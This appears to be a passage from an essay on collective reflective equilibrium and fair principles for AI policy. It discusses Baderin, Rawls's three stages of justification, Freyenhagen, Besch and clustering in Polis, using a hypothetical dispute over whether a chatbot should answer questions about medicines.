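A score can also be high without any reasoning. If a population consisted of two parties whose members recited their party's arguments and policies from memory, members of the same party would agree on both and members of different parties would disagree on both, so the index would be high. A rise in the score over the course of a forum is therefore better evidence of reasoning than a single high score.

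The index also conflicts with Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus. Tom and Marta want the same policy for opposite reasons, and this lowers their group's score on the index. An overlapping consensus allows for such differences, so a chatbot policy could have all the support Rawls wanted and the group's score could still fall. Whether differing reasons should lower the score depends on what the members of a group are supposed to share in a collective equilibrium.

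### Whose judgments, whose principles

Philosophers disagree about whether reflective equilibrium is an individual or a public method. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective equilibrium: individual or public?*, separates the dispute into three questions: who supplies the principles, who supplies the judgments about cases, and who reconciles the two.

| Account | Principles | Judgments about cases | Reconciling them |
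|---|---|---|---|
| Norman Daniels | Philosopher | Philosopher | Philosopher |
| Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit | Philosopher and public | Philosopher and public | Philosopher, perhaps with the public |
| David Miller | Public | Philosopher | Philosopher |
| Early Rawls | Philosopher | Public | Philosopher |

Wolff and de-Shalit interviewed people about disadvantage and revised their own theory in response. Baderin thinks this expects too much of the public's contribution, and she defends the last arrangement. Unlike most other people, a philosopher may be committed to a principle and judge cases to fit it, in which case those judgments give the principle little support.

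In the trolley experiments, the order of the cases influenced philosophers as much as anyone else, which weakens the objection that philosophers' judgments are more considered. But many people outside philosophy will have given the case only a few seconds' thought, so her argument favours asking the public in a way that gives them time to think.

Baderin's arrangement avoids the discursive dilemma because one person does all the reconciling and can notice a contradiction. The resulting equilibrium is that person's, though it is built partly from other people's judgments. Baderin can accept this because she treats the method as a search for moral truth rather than a way of making decisions legitimate, which she doubts it would do well. Political agreement often depends on leaving deeper divisions alone, and reflective equilibrium exposes them. The deliberative polls fit this worry, since participants'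 favourites diverged on most issues. If every citizen reached a wide equilibrium, there might be less agreement than a quick vote suggests.

### Rawls's three stages

Rawls hoped citizens could share a conception of justice despite such divisions. Freyenhagen (2011), in *Taking reasonable pluralism seriously*, explains the three stages of justification that Rawls set out in a reply to Habermas:

1. Pro tanto justification, meaning justification as far as it goes. Citizens start from political values and judgments they share, and bring these and a set of principles into reflective equilibrium. They check that the result can answer all or nearly all basic political questions.
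2. Full justification. Each citizen asks whether her own religion or philosophy allows her to accept this conception and to give it priority in political matters.
3. Public justification. Citizens find out whether the others, or enough of them, have accepted it too.

Each citizen accepts or rejects the whole conception rather than voting on each claim, so the group cannot end up with Priya's premises and Tom's conclusion. But there may be no conception that enough people accept. If Priya, Tom and Marta each proposed their complete view, each view would get one vote. They would need a fourth proposal, perhaps that the chatbot should give the warnings but no doses. The three stages can test such a proposal but cannot produce one.

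Freyenhagen doubts that the second stage will succeed in the cases that matter most. Someone whose religion condemns abortion has to put political values ahead of that conviction in politics. Rawls replies that political values are very great values, but Freyenhagen says this merely asserts the point in dispute. He would settle for agreement on avoiding great evils such as oppression, which people can accept for prudent as well as moral reasons. Such an agreement requires less of people, but it would give a chatbot's designers little guidance on anything less serious than cruelty.

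Besch argues in *Patterns of Justification* that actual people must accept the conception. Rawls's imagined choice behind a veil of ignorance can suggest principles, but they are justified only if "you and I, here and now" can endorse them on reflection. If actual reasonable citizens cannot reconcile the principles with their considered judgments, the principles may be at fault. General reflective equilibrium, in which everyone affirms the same conception, is therefore the test of whether a conception is reasonable at all.

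On this reading, neither a philosopher nor a company can complete the justification on the public's behalf. But only "reasonable" citizens count, and Besch takes these to be people who do not reject the main liberal political values. He acknowledges that a decent and thoughtful person could fall outside this group. Excluding some of the people least likely to agree makes the requirement of universal agreement easier to meet.

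### Fair principles for people who go on disagreeing

If disagreement is going to last, a population can look for fair principles instead of trying to settle which morality is true. A principle is fair if it does not simply impose some people's values on the rest. For AI, such principles could come from at least three places.

Human rights are one point of agreement, because people from many traditions support them for different reasons. Rights against violence have wide support but leave most of a chatbot's choices open. Rights to education or health care would guide more of those choices, but fewer people accept them.

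Behind a veil of ignorance, everyone reasons from the same position, so there are no differing judgments to combine. People who did not know their own religion or wealth would probably want AI to be safe, to remain under some human control and to benefit the worst off. On Besch's reading, though, actual people still have to endorse the result.

The third is a democratic vote. Its advantage is that people actually take part, but List and Pettit's theorem applies to it, so votes on separate propositions can produce inconsistent collective judgments. Voters can avoid the worst of this by choosing between complete proposals that somebody has already checked for consistency.

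### When the population settles into clusters

A population might finish this process with several coherent and lasting views but no general equilibrium. Whether that is a failure depends on what the organisers wanted to know. If they asked what people value on reflection, several clusters of views may be the correct answer, and a single statement that everyone could tolerate would misrepresent it. By Rawls's later standards, the result would be a failure only if people in different clusters could not endorse the same political principles.

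Organisers should check that the clusters are real, because the software behind Polis divides any set of voters into groups, even if the population has no distinct camps. A cluster deserves more trust if its members keep their views when asked again some weeks later, have heard the other clusters' arguments, and hold reasons that support the policy they want. Stable views are not enough on their own, since camps that have never listened to each other can be just as stable as those that have.

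A chatbot still has to do something when the user asks about medicines. In the larger population, 40% share Priya's view, 35% Tom's and 25% Marta's. Tom's and Marta's groups, 60% in total, want the chatbot to answer, and a fair vote between answering and refusing would settle the matter for now. But it would be a mistake to report only the 60%. Marta's group wants an answer because it thinks the risk is small. If good evidence showed that such answers cause serious harm, her group would have to change sides under its own rule, and 65% would want the chatbot to refuse.
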